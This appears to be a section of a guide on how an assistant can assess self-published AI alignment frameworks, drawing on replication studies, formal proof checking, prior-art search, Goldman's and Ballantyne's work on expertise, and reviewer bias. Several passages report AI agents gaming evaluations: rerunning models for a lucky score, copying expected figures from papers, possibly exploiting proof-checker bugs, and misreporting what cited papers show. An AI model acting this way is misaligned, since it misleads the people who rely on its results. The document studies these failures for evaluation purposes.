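Prior art is earlier work that contains the same idea or result. Finding it may weaken the author's claim to credit, but it often helps the user, because someone may already have tested the idea.

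Since a search for an author's coined terms finds mostly the author's own pages, the assistant should search for the definition instead. For the invented prompt discussed earlier, searching for "coherence with human intent" would find nothing useful, but searching for models that abandon correct answers under pressure would find years of work on sycophancy. It also helps to ask what economists, control engineers or philosophers would call the same problem.

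Finding no earlier work is weak evidence that an idea is new. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI tools by asking them to find every article containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern. Researchers had already found 102 such articles by hand. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. Much of the problem was access. When the researchers logged two of the tools in to a university library, one went from 42 articles to 82 and the other from 15 to 79. Alignment researchers put more of their work online for free than meteorologists do, so paywalls should matter less. But searching for an idea is harder than searching for a fixed phrase, because earlier work may have used a different name for it.

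### Making new work sound old

Assistants also make the opposite mistake. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. The papers had appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind excluded them from the search results, so the right answer was always that nobody had yet studied the question. He asked six leading AI systems each question twice, once as an ordinary request from a researcher about to start a project, and once, in a fresh session with the same search results, requiring a yes or no answer.

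GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but in its ordinary answers it said so plainly for only 8%, a gap of 90 percentage points. It usually acknowledged that the question was open but described related papers as having already done most of the research. The gap for the other five systems was between 30 and 62 points. When someone had already answered a question, all six systems said so plainly 88% to 100% of the time. The gap was wider in more capable models, even though their yes-or-no judgements were more accurate.

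The most closely related paper caused much of the hedging. Zyskind repeated the experiment with questions he made by altering one or two parts of a published study. The systems hedged in 61% of answers when the list of related papers included that study, and in 33% when he replaced it with a paper on the same general topic. The systems also exaggerated what the papers they cited showed. On the 40 accepted-paper questions, they claimed 43 times that a paper answered all or nearly all of the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When asked to check the papers separately, the systems rejected 31 of those 34.

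An assistant that does this to a self-published framework makes a dismissal error about its originality. An author who is told that the idea is "substantially studied" may give it up. In Zyskind's experiment, other AI models played researchers who read the answers and decided what to do. They hardly ever recommended dropping a project, but they advised explaining what was new about it 84% of the time after an answer that did not plainly call the question open, compared with 23% after one that did. Nobody has measured the effect on human researchers.

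His remedy is to assemble the answer from the model's own separate judgements:

1. Ask in a fresh session, with the same papers, whether anyone has answered the question, and require a yes or no.
2. Check each cited paper against the parts of the question, such as the setting, the method and the outcome.
3. Fill in a template that begins with the yes-or-no judgement, then states what the closest paper leaves unanswered, then lists the other papers as related work.

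This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Telling the models to put their judgement first did much less, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound half solved. When all six systems had the same papers, that instruction raised the share of plain answers from 52% to 63%, compared with 92% for the template.

The template passes on any mistake in the judgement. Two of the systems wrongly judged that 15% to 18% of the open questions had already been studied, and their rebuilt answers were wrong just as often. AI models also did the grading, and most of the questions concerned machine learning. Still, an assistant loses little by asking whether anyone has answered a specific question instead of how novel the framework is. When Zyskind had the models grade novelty from 1 to 5, the grades ranked an open question above a studied one only 52% of the time, close to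 chance. The models' estimates of the probability that someone had already studied the question did so 84% of the time.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Someone has to check a theorem's proof to establish whether the theorem is true, because checking the references and searching for earlier work can't show this. A computer can now check the proof, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows.

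The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was the hardest test so far. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and no paper that people could read. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The next day, volunteers certified it as correct. They had applied four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof met each of them:

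- Does the formal statement match the real one? Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already had a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false theorem.

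The last question became more pressing during 2026. AI models found several bugs in Lean's kernel, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the two proven checkers, reports not having seen an AI do this without being asked. The risk is still a reason to use several checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

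These checks would have certified the same files if an unknown person had posted them on Zenodo, because they didn't depend on Alpöge's reputation or on anyone understanding his argument. A computer check would also have spared Thomas Royen most of his wait for recognition. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis in ordinary prose, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Reading a proof with AI takes less work than formalising it and is a good first step, but finding no error doesn't prove that there is none.

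Formalising proofs used to be a specialist's job, but *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model formalise their own papers. An assistant could therefore try to formalise a framework's theorems, whose proofs are usually much shorter than research-level ones. A failed attempt wouldn't refute a theorem, because the assistant may lack the skill or the library may lack the necessary definitions.

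### What a valid theorem can leave out

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they think. Buzzard gives an example that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Sometimes the code correctly proves a different theorem from the paper's. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could assume so.

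Self-published work can have the same problem in a more extreme form. *The dissolution of the Riemann Hypothesis.lean4* (2025), a Zenodo record, offers Lean code by an author who counts 1 as a prime number. This ruins a famous formula of Euler's,

ζ(*s*) = Π 1/(1 − *p*⁻ˢ), multiplying over the primes *p*,

because the factor for *p* = 1 would be 1/0. The author concludes that the formula is unsound and that the hypothesis "dissolves". But Euler's formula concerns primes as mathematicians define them, and they can state the Riemann hypothesis without mentioning primes at all. Even if Lean accepted every line of the code, it would have no bearing on the hypothesis.

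Theorems about alignment are more exposed to this than theorems about numbers, because Mathlib has no expert-approved definition of an aligned AI system. Each author has to supply one. Suppose that *R*(*a*) is how good an action *a* really is for people, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that *Q*(*a*) is an AI's estimate of it. An author calls the AI "aligned" if *Q*(*a*) is within *ε* of *R*(*a*) for every possible action. The AI takes the action *b* with the highest estimate, while the best action for people is *c*. Then

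*R*(*b*) ≥ *Q*(*b*) − *ε* ≥ *Q*(*c*) − *ε* ≥ *R*(*c*) − 2*ε*.

The first and last steps use the definition of "aligned", and the middle step holds because the AI preferred *b* to *c*. With *ε* = 0.05, the AI's choice is never more than 0.1 worse than the best one. The author can truthfully claim to have a machine-checked proof that aligned AI is safe.

The theorem is hard to apply because *ε* has to cover the error for "every possible action". Suppose a real system's estimates are almost perfect, but it overrates one action in a million by 0.9. Then *ε* is at least 0.9, and the theorem's limit on the loss is at least 1.8. The whole scale is only 1 long, so the theorem guarantees nothing. An AI that searches for the highest estimate is also unusually likely to find the one action it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's over-optimised language models behaved this way. The theorem is still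 true, but it doesn't apply to any of the systems in their experiment.

An assistant examining such a theorem can first ask for an example that satisfies all the assumptions and check it in Lean. If no example exists, the assumptions contradict one another, and any conclusion follows from them. The assistant can then ask how to test whether a real system satisfies the assumptions. In this case, that would require an experiment comparing the AI's estimates with human judgement on the actions the AI ranks highest.

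### Running the experiment again

An assistant can compare a framework's code with its text before running anything. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an AI agent do this for 100 randomly chosen papers from the conference. The agent found code for 87 of them and reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did. It could locate code that produced every result it traced for only 8 of the 100 papers. Eleven researchers judged 120 of its findings and rated 1.7% as incorrect. Incomplete code is therefore not unique to self-published frameworks, but the assistant can still point out which results have no code behind them.

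If the code works, the assistant should first run it unchanged. It can then add a control if the author left one out, such as an ordinary prompt of the same length. Next it can change the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's chance choices, and report all the results. If a method works with only one seed in five, the result was probably luck. The assistant can then try other models and wordings. If a prompt reduces deception in one model but not in four similar ones, the author may have found a quirk of that model. If the prompt stops working when paraphrased, the theory behind it probably doesn't explain why it worked.

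The hardest flaw to spot is selective reporting, where an author tries many versions of something and reports only the best result. Suppose an author tests 20 equally good versions of a prompt, and chance typically moves each score by 2 points. The best of the 20 will look nearly 4 points better than average. With 150 versions, the best will look about 5 points better. Each score may be reported accurately, but choosing the highest one exaggerates how good that prompt is, and the author may not realise this. Testing the winning version again on new questions corrects the bias. An assistant can also look for signs of selection, such as an oddly specific prompt, a benchmark that nobody else uses, or a table with one model missing.

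AI agents do this too. Chen and colleagues had agents devise training methods against ten alignment failures, and caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

### A testbed for alignment methods

The system that Chen and colleagues built for these automated alignment researchers also shows how an assistant could test an outsider's method. Each method is a program that trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip used to train AI models. A separate program then scores the result on three to five benchmarks for the failure in question. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

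share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gets zero. This penalises methods that only teach a model to pass one test. The agents never see the test questions, and each describes its method in writing before seeing any result, so it can't reinterpret the outcome afterwards. The team then tests the best methods on the held-back benchmark, in simulated conversations that try to provoke the bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

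The team collected 30 written proposals from 28 experienced researchers, implemented each one as described, trained a model with three seeds, and scored it like any other method. An assistant could do the same for a framework that describes a training method, whether its author is a professor or a hobbyist. Running one of the agents cost roughly $4 an hour, excluding the GPU. A poor score would not be unusual. The proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and on three of those seven, no researcher's idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

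But small tests can miss side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They used only 200 to 300 questions for each, so the test could catch only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods made all ten models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet all of them passed. The team acknowledges that this check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller decline. Anyone who wants to use such a method in a product would need a larger test.

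### How well agents reproduce papers

An assistant that fails to reproduce a result has to work out whether the result is wrong or the assistant made a mistake. In CORE-Bench, an older benchmark, agents rerun code that the benchmark's creators had already found to work, and recent models do this almost perfectly. Results from ordinary papers are much harder to reproduce. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, along with whatever the papers' authors had released. The agents had to reproduce one central number from each paper to within a set tolerance.

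| What the papers' authors released | Number of papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

These failures don't show that the papers were wrong. None of the four agents ran on one of the strongest models available, and failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. The agents' most common mistake was to code the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The stronger agents also got partway much more often than they finished. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, got at least a partial result on 67% of the papers without a trained model.

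Papers also leave out details that a reader needs. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) treat replication as a kind of research because the agent has to work out these details. They gave agents an hour and one-seventh of a GPU to recreate a figure the agents couldn't see, and asked for a faithful smaller version when the original experiment was too big. Faraday, a model they trained to do this by directing a larger coding agent, beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks. So when an experiment is too big to run in full, an assistant can still try a smaller version, which can show whether an effect appears at all, but not how large it would be at full scale.

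Two bigger efforts covered papers from ICML 2026, another leading conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event run by the AI company Hugging Face, in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. They confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 12% (266 papers), and found a false or disputed claim in 23%. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI, a company co-founded by a University of Chicago professor, looked at the 168 papers chosen for talks. It completed reproductions of 105, but confirmed more than 80% of the claims in only 8. These results don't conflict, because the 51% includes every paper with at least one confirmed claim, while the 8 had to pass the 80% threshold.

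Different teams in Hugging Face's event reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so one agent's success or failure is not conclusive. The organisers rechecked every claim that a team reported as false, and an assistant should likewise recheck a framework's experiment before telling anyone that it doesn't work. The assistant should also keep the logs behind each number, because agents sometimes copy the expected figure from the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues gave zero to any run that did this.

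### Grades of replication

People use "replicated" for several different things, and some count for much more than others.

| Kind of replication | What success makes less likely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The author runs the same code again with new seeds | A lucky run | Selective reporting, or a bug |
| Someone else runs the author's code | Misreported numbers | A bug in the code |
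| Someone else writes new code from the description | A bug, or an undocumented trick | A quirk of the model or benchmark |
| Someone tests the claim on new models or tasks | A result that depends on one setting | Failure in settings nobody has tried |

A failure means something different in each row. If a careful person runs the author's code in the same setting and gets a different answer, the reported result is in serious doubt. If new code fails to reproduce the result, the paper's description may have left something out. Salunkhe and colleagues recount that, before AI agents could do this work, one long-running project reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code. Many of the other 93 may have been sound. A failure on a new model often only narrows the claim, as it did with the logit lens.

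Whether a test is independent is also separate from whether it uses a new setting. Chen and colleagues showed that their agents' methods work in a new setting, on larger models, but the same team ran both tests, so an error in how they measure deception could have affected both. Muon has support that is both independent and from a new setting, since people with no connection to Jordan used it on much larger models. An assistant's own rerun is independent of the author in most respects, though less so if the author used the same AI model to write the code.

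### When nobody has tried

An assistant will find no replications of most self-published frameworks, which is also normal for published research. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), a yearly venue for replication studies that is now part of NeurIPS, accepted 16 papers in 2026, while NeurIPS 2025 alone had at least 3,414. Replication earns researchers little credit, and few people have read the average Zenodo upload, so nobody would have replicated it whether it was sound or not. The lack of a replication is therefore very weak evidence against a framework.

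A lack of replication becomes stronger evidence against a result as more people have had the chance and a reason to try. If thousands of developers have downloaded a prompt over a year and none has published a comparison in its favour, that is mildly discouraging, because successes with Muon and the methods for longer context appeared within months. It also matters why nobody has tried. An author who released code and questions has made replication easy and can't be blamed if others were busy. If the author reports a 40% reduction in deception but names neither the model nor the questions, nobody could replicate it, and the assistant should say so instead of describing the result as "not yet replicated".

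The lack of a replication may be weak evidence against a framework, but it means that only the author's evidence supports the claim. Even an assistant that doesn't count the missing replication against the framework can't report the author's figure as an established fact.

### How far cheap tests reach

Testing now takes so little time and compute that an assistant should often run a test instead of estimating its result. Testing a claim about a system prompt requires only a few thousand replies from a model, with no training. Testing a claim about a training method may take half an hour on a GPU for each seed. If a public benchmark exists, an agent would learn more from a day of testing than from any amount of reasoning about where the author posted the document.

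The median cost of fully reproducing a paper in SAI's review was about $8,900, and 17 papers would have cost more than $100,000 each. Few users will pay that much to settle a doubt about a self-published paper. A smaller version of the experiment may be affordable, but its result, whether positive or negative, may not hold for larger models. Still, results from a weaker model can carry over to a stronger one. In one trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a broad test of alignment, against 72% for the model Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Outsiders can't repeat that trial because they have no access to unreleased versions of such models.

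A more basic limit is that no test exists for some claims. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure, and they warn that their results may not extend to problems such as eliciting latent knowledge. They also expect some failures to appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, which makes each trial slow and expensive. Many frameworks deal with these problems, or with AI systems that don't exist yet. A good score on today's deception benchmarks would show that such a framework's method does something useful now, but even repeated runs wouldn't show that it will stop a more capable system from deceiving people who can't check its answers.

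## What an author's record, endorsements and prose style show

When a claim has no test, or the test costs more than the user will pay, an assistant may fall back on what it can learn about the author. People who know no medicine have always had to choose doctors this way. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose sensibly between two supposed experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence:

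- the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other
- agreement from additional experts
- other experts' appraisals of the two, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

### Applying Goldman's list to an unknown author

A novice can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but Goldman thought a novice could still notice who answers objections. An expert who rebuts every point, when the opponent rebuts none, probably knows more about the subject. Someone who self-publishes a framework rarely has an opponent, so an assistant can instead look for answers to the standard objections in the document or in the author's replies to comments. Goldman warned that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

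Unlike Goldman's novice, an assistant can also check some of the premises. It should do so where possible, because rating people may not settle much. A reply to Goldman, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, casts doubt on whether novices can reliably resolve a dispute by assessing the experts.

Agreement from other people helps only if they would have been less likely to agree with something false. Suppose that a researcher, *X*, endorses a framework and then a second person, *Y*, does too. Goldman's analysis compares how probable the two endorsements are if the framework is sound and if it is not:

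P(*X* and *Y* | sound) / P(*X* and *Y* | unsound) = [P(*X* | sound) / P(*X* | unsound)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, sound) / P(*Y* | *X*, unsound)].

Suppose *X* endorses 60% of sound frameworks and 20% of unsound ones, so the first bracket is 3. If *Y* is a follower who repeats 80% of *X*'s endorsements whether or not they are right, the second bracket is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the total stays at 3 no matter how many such followers are added. If *Y* instead reruns the experiments and agrees with 80% of *X*'s correct endorsements but only 20% of the mistaken ones, the second bracket is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the total rises to 12.

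Some authors also report that several chatbots praised their framework. Chatbots are sycophantic and would probably have praised an unsound framework almost as warmly, so their praise is very weak evidence that the framework is sound.

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement. Examiners award a degree when they judge that a student has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore decent evidence that an author can run a proper comparison, but much weaker evidence for a new theory of coherence, which the examiners never saw.

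An author's interests are often easier to discover than their competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs that found 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies' choice of drugs to study could explain part of the gap, but a reader would still want to know who paid. Someone who publishes an alignment framework may be selling a certification scheme or a book based on it. Researchers at AI companies have interests too, since they may want their employer's methods to look safe.

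### Checked results and standing

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. He argued that even a novice can assess one, because some claims are hard to judge when an expert makes them but easy to check later. In 2000, few people could have said whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that other people don't.

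A framework author's track record is the list of their earlier claims that other people have checked. It might include a method that strangers ran successfully, a theorem whose proof a computer verified, or a flaw that a company confirmed in its own model. A degree, a job at a well-known laboratory and a large following give the author standing, which depends on what other people believe about them. Goldman likewise distinguishes real experts from people with a reputation for expertise.

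An author's standing is some evidence of ability, since people with proven ability often train or hire others who have it. It is less direct evidence than the author's results, so an assistant should look for those. A pseudonymous hobbyist whose last three methods worked for other people has a better record than a professor who has never tested a method on a language model.

A list of successes can mislead if the author leaves out the failures. If 100 people each made five yes-or-no predictions about AI by tossing a coin, about three would get all five right, and those three would be the most likely to mention it in their next paper. Goldman points out that luck is a much less plausible explanation when a question has countless possible answers, such as how to land a spacecraft on the moon. The same is largely true of finding a training method that works.

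Nobody can yet check claims about AI systems far more capable than people, so even well-known researchers have no track record of being right about them, however good their record with current models. An assistant should therefore give an established researcher a smaller advantage over an unknown author on these claims than on whether a prompt reduces deception in current models.

### When expertise carries over

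People who write alignment frameworks often come from other fields, so an assistant has to decide how far their expertise extends. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes experts who judge questions in fields where they lack competence. One of its examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it didn't work.

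On Ballantyne's account, an expert has enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions, which he calls hybridized, need evidence or skills from several fields. Whether a model can be honest is one, because it involves both what honesty is and how training shapes a model. A philosopher who writes about training may be trespassing outside their expertise, and so may an engineer at a leading laboratory who writes about moral theory.

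Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer: the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, the trespasser's own evidence is already conclusive, or the trespasser's skills carry over. He thinks experts can seldom justify any of them. He draws on psychological research on learning to assess whether skills carry over.

In one experiment, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target, and some of them first learned how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, which made for a very similar task, those boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit it again. In another study, Brazilian children who could do calculations while selling food in the street failed at similar problems on paper in a school setting. Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how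 old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number.

An assistant can therefore ask how closely each claim resembles the author's earlier work. A mathematician's skill should help a lot with checking whether a theorem about reward functions follows from its assumptions, but much less with deciding whether real training satisfies those assumptions. Ballantyne would also want a track record in the new field. He compares an expert entering a new field to a classical pianist who claims to play bebop without having studied jazz, and who should demonstrate the ability by playing some.

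Trespassing makes an author's confidence less reasonable, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Ballantyne doesn't object to people investigating questions outside their field, and he recommends working with someone who knows that field. Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but must also know when and to whom to defer, which includes taking existing debates very seriously. An assistant can see some of this in the text. An outsider who explains the other field's main objections and says which claims depend on its findings has done much of what Levy and Varley ask.

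### How names and affiliations affect AI reviewers

Even if an author's identity is useful evidence, an assistant may give it the wrong weight. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They took ten published papers, replaced the real authors with 40 invented names, and assigned each name to Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states. The model then judged every combination 50 times, as a journal editor and as a specialist reviewer. Including some anonymous versions for comparison, the test produced 402,500 responses.

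The reviewer recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when the prompt included a name and affiliation, which is about a quarter of the 6.7% average rejection rate. Authors at little-known universities also appear to have done slightly better than anonymous authors, so the difference isn't evidence of favouritism towards elite universities. The result is less secure than it might seem from the total of 402,500, because only 500 of the recommendations were for anonymous papers, and 1.7% of 500 is eight or nine rejections.

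The penalty for a low-prestige affiliation is better supported but small. For identical papers, the editor's quality scores were about 1.0% lower and the reviewer's about 0.6% lower, or at most one point on a 100-point scale. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences and remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Rejections also rose by 0.5 points, but the evidence for this is weaker. The increase was significantly larger for women than for men, by 1.6 points.

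These papers were good enough for a leading journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect identity to matter more for borderline work. They cite an audit of nine models reviewing machine-learning papers that also found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions, so the bias isn't unique to GPT-4o-mini. But all the invented authors had a university affiliation, so the experiment can't show how the model would have treated someone listed as an "Independent Researcher".

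Identity can also push models in the opposite direction. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share a paywalled article, a private dataset or a CV with only one of two people. The two differed only in nationality, with one from the Global North (mostly rich countries) and the other from the Global South (mostly poorer countries).

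| Model | Chose the person from the Global South |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% |

The three large models' choices depended mostly on national income. When both people came from equally rich countries, Claude had no clear preference, Gemini had a weak one for the Global South, and GPT-4o leaned towards the Global North. The two small models preferred the Global North regardless of income. In a second experiment, the models chose among four people of different academic rank. GPT-4o and Gemini nearly always picked a PhD candidate over a tenured professor, whereas Claude usually picked the professor when the request was for a CV.

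AlDahoul and colleagues measured who gets help, not whose work is sound. Favouring the person with fewer resources is a defensible way to break a tie, but an assistant would be too credulous if it believed a framework more readily because its author had fewer resources. In a pilot study, the models considered requests one at a time and approved them all, so the preferences appeared only when the models had to choose. An assistant that has to pick five of fifty frameworks for a user to read faces a similar choice.

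Human reviewers have shown a much larger bias in at least one experiment. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) asked researchers to review a paper written jointly by a prominent author and a little-known one. The prominent author was Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and the other was his former student Sabiou Inoua, according to *Pandora's Box*. When reviewers saw just Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw just Inoua's. Smith's name also attracted more reviewers, as 38.5% of those invited agreed to review when they saw his name, against 28.5% for Inoua's. The experimenters therefore compared verdicts among people who had agreed before seeing any name.

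The 42-point gap between Smith and Inoua is far larger than anything Howell and colleagues found, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini is fairer than people. A Nobel laureate and an unknown student differ more in prestige than two universities do, and the human reviewers were judging a new submission, where their decisions were easier to sway in either direction. The human result also comes from a single paper. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* points out that controlled experiments on human reviewers are scarce and sometimes contradict one another.

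### Testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to believe a speaker less than the speaker deserves. One of her main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where the jury disbelieves a Black defendant who is telling the truth. She argues that this wrongs the speaker and also keeps the hearer from learning something true. Wrongly dismissing a framework out of prejudice about its author's background is therefore unfair as well as inaccurate. An assistant that refuses to believe a claim because it lacks evidence isn't being unjust in this way, as long as it would ask a famous author for the same evidence.

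Prejudice can also enter through cues that look neutral. AlDahoul and colleagues cite an argument that publication fees cause testimonial injustice because they keep some scholars, particularly those from the Global South, out of the journals that readers trust. An assistant that judges work by its venue would put these scholars at a further disadvantage, even if it never considered their nationality.

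### Why polish no longer shows effort

A forty-page document with clear prose, tidy equations and a full bibliography once took weeks to produce, and many people with little to report would have given up. Polish was therefore a rough sign that an author had worked on the subject. Polish now takes very little time. Raphael Wimmer, a researcher at the University of Regensburg, took 54 seconds to write up an experiment he had never performed, using an OpenAI writing tool, according to a Nature article quoted in *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026).

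In the same article, Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who co-founded arXiv, said its volunteer moderators used to gauge a paper's merit partly by how well it engaged with the relevant literature and methods. He said they no longer can, because readers often can't recognise low-quality AI papers from the abstract, or even by skimming the whole text.

Professional-looking text can mislead language models too. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in The Lancet Digital Health, gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims, according to heise online's *Medical False Statements*. Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, reports smaller totals of nine models and just over a million prompts in *Can Medical AI Lie?* The models accepted roughly 32% of the claims overall and almost 47% of those in hospital discharge notes, according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language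 Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*. They accepted only about 9% of claims in casual language, according to Particle.news' *Lancet Study Finds Popular Chatbots Endorse Harmful Medical Myths When Phrased Clinically*.

Style may not explain the whole difference. The discharge notes were real, but doctors had inserted a single false statement into each, so the falsehood appeared among true details about a patient. Many alignment frameworks similarly contain an untested claim about a prompt in the middle of an accurate summary of other people's research. If an assistant's verdict changes when it judges the claim alone, as one plain sentence, the surrounding text was affecting the verdict.

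### Signs of AI writing

Readers often take stock phrases and a suspiciously even structure as signs that an AI wrote a text, and conclude that the work is bad. Some evidence links heavy AI use to worse prose. *Flooded Zones Part 1* describes a study by Gartenberg and colleagues of submissions to the journal Organization Science. Manuscripts with more AI text had more jargon and were harder to read. But jargon and readability are measures of the prose, so they can't show whether the research was sound.

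AI-written text is also common at respected venues. Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, estimated that AI wrote more than half the text in 9% of submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and all of the text in 21% of the reviews.

Even if AI prose predicts unsound work, rejecting every framework that has it could discard much of the sound work too. Suppose that 20 of 100 frameworks are sound, and that AI wrote half of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones. Then 10 of the 74 AI-written frameworks are sound (about 14%), compared with 10 of the other 26 (about 38%). AI prose is a warning sign in this example, but a reader who rejected every framework with it would lose half of the sound ones.

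Detectors also make mistakes. One that wrongly flagged 2% of human-written posts would mislabel ten a month on a forum that gets 500 such posts. People who write formal, formulaic English, perhaps because it is their second language, may be especially at risk. Even a correct flag can mislead, because the author may have used AI only to translate or tidy the text. Text that an AI wrote badly can also be correct, as Liam Price's proof of the Erdős conjecture was.

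LessWrong users have argued over whether the forum should judge a text by its origin or its content. One user objected to a plan to label AI-written passages, complaining that people who automate alignment research would have to do good work and then persuade others to read it despite the label. The user wanted moderators to filter out bad content instead, and suggested a form of credit that trusted members would lose if they repeatedly posted junk.

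A moderator replied that members could already use AI in the research itself, and challenged the critic to look through the rejected posts and say whether unlabelled AI text would improve the forum. The moderator also doubted that current models could do alignment research by themselves. That doubt now looks too strong, since the agents built by Chen and colleagues outperformed experienced researchers on several well-defined problems. But the point about volume still holds, because moderators who face hundreds of posts a month need a quick filter. Provenance is quick to check, though an assistant assessing one document needs the label much less.

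### Costly and cheap signals

A signal separates sound work from unsound work only if it is harder to produce for unsound work. The table gives rough estimates of how hard each signal now is to produce for an author whose framework doesn't work.

| Signal | Cost to an author with an unsound framework |
|---|---|
| Fluent prose, equations and neat formatting | Minutes with an AI model |
| A DOI, a hash and mirror copies | Almost nothing |
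| A section on limitations | Minutes with an AI model |
| Followers and testimonials | Some money, or helpful friends |
| A link to code | Minutes, if nobody runs it |
| A correct prediction, published in advance | Luck, or many hidden failures |
| A result that strangers can reproduce | High, unless the test itself is flawed |
| A computer-checked proof of the stated theorem | Close to impossible if the theorem is false |

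As soon as authors know which signals readers look for, only those in the lower rows keep their value, because they are checks or depend on someone doing a check. Goldman mentions a similar problem with demeanour, which is an especially poor guide to expertise where people pay well for demeanour itself, as they do with expert witnesses in court.

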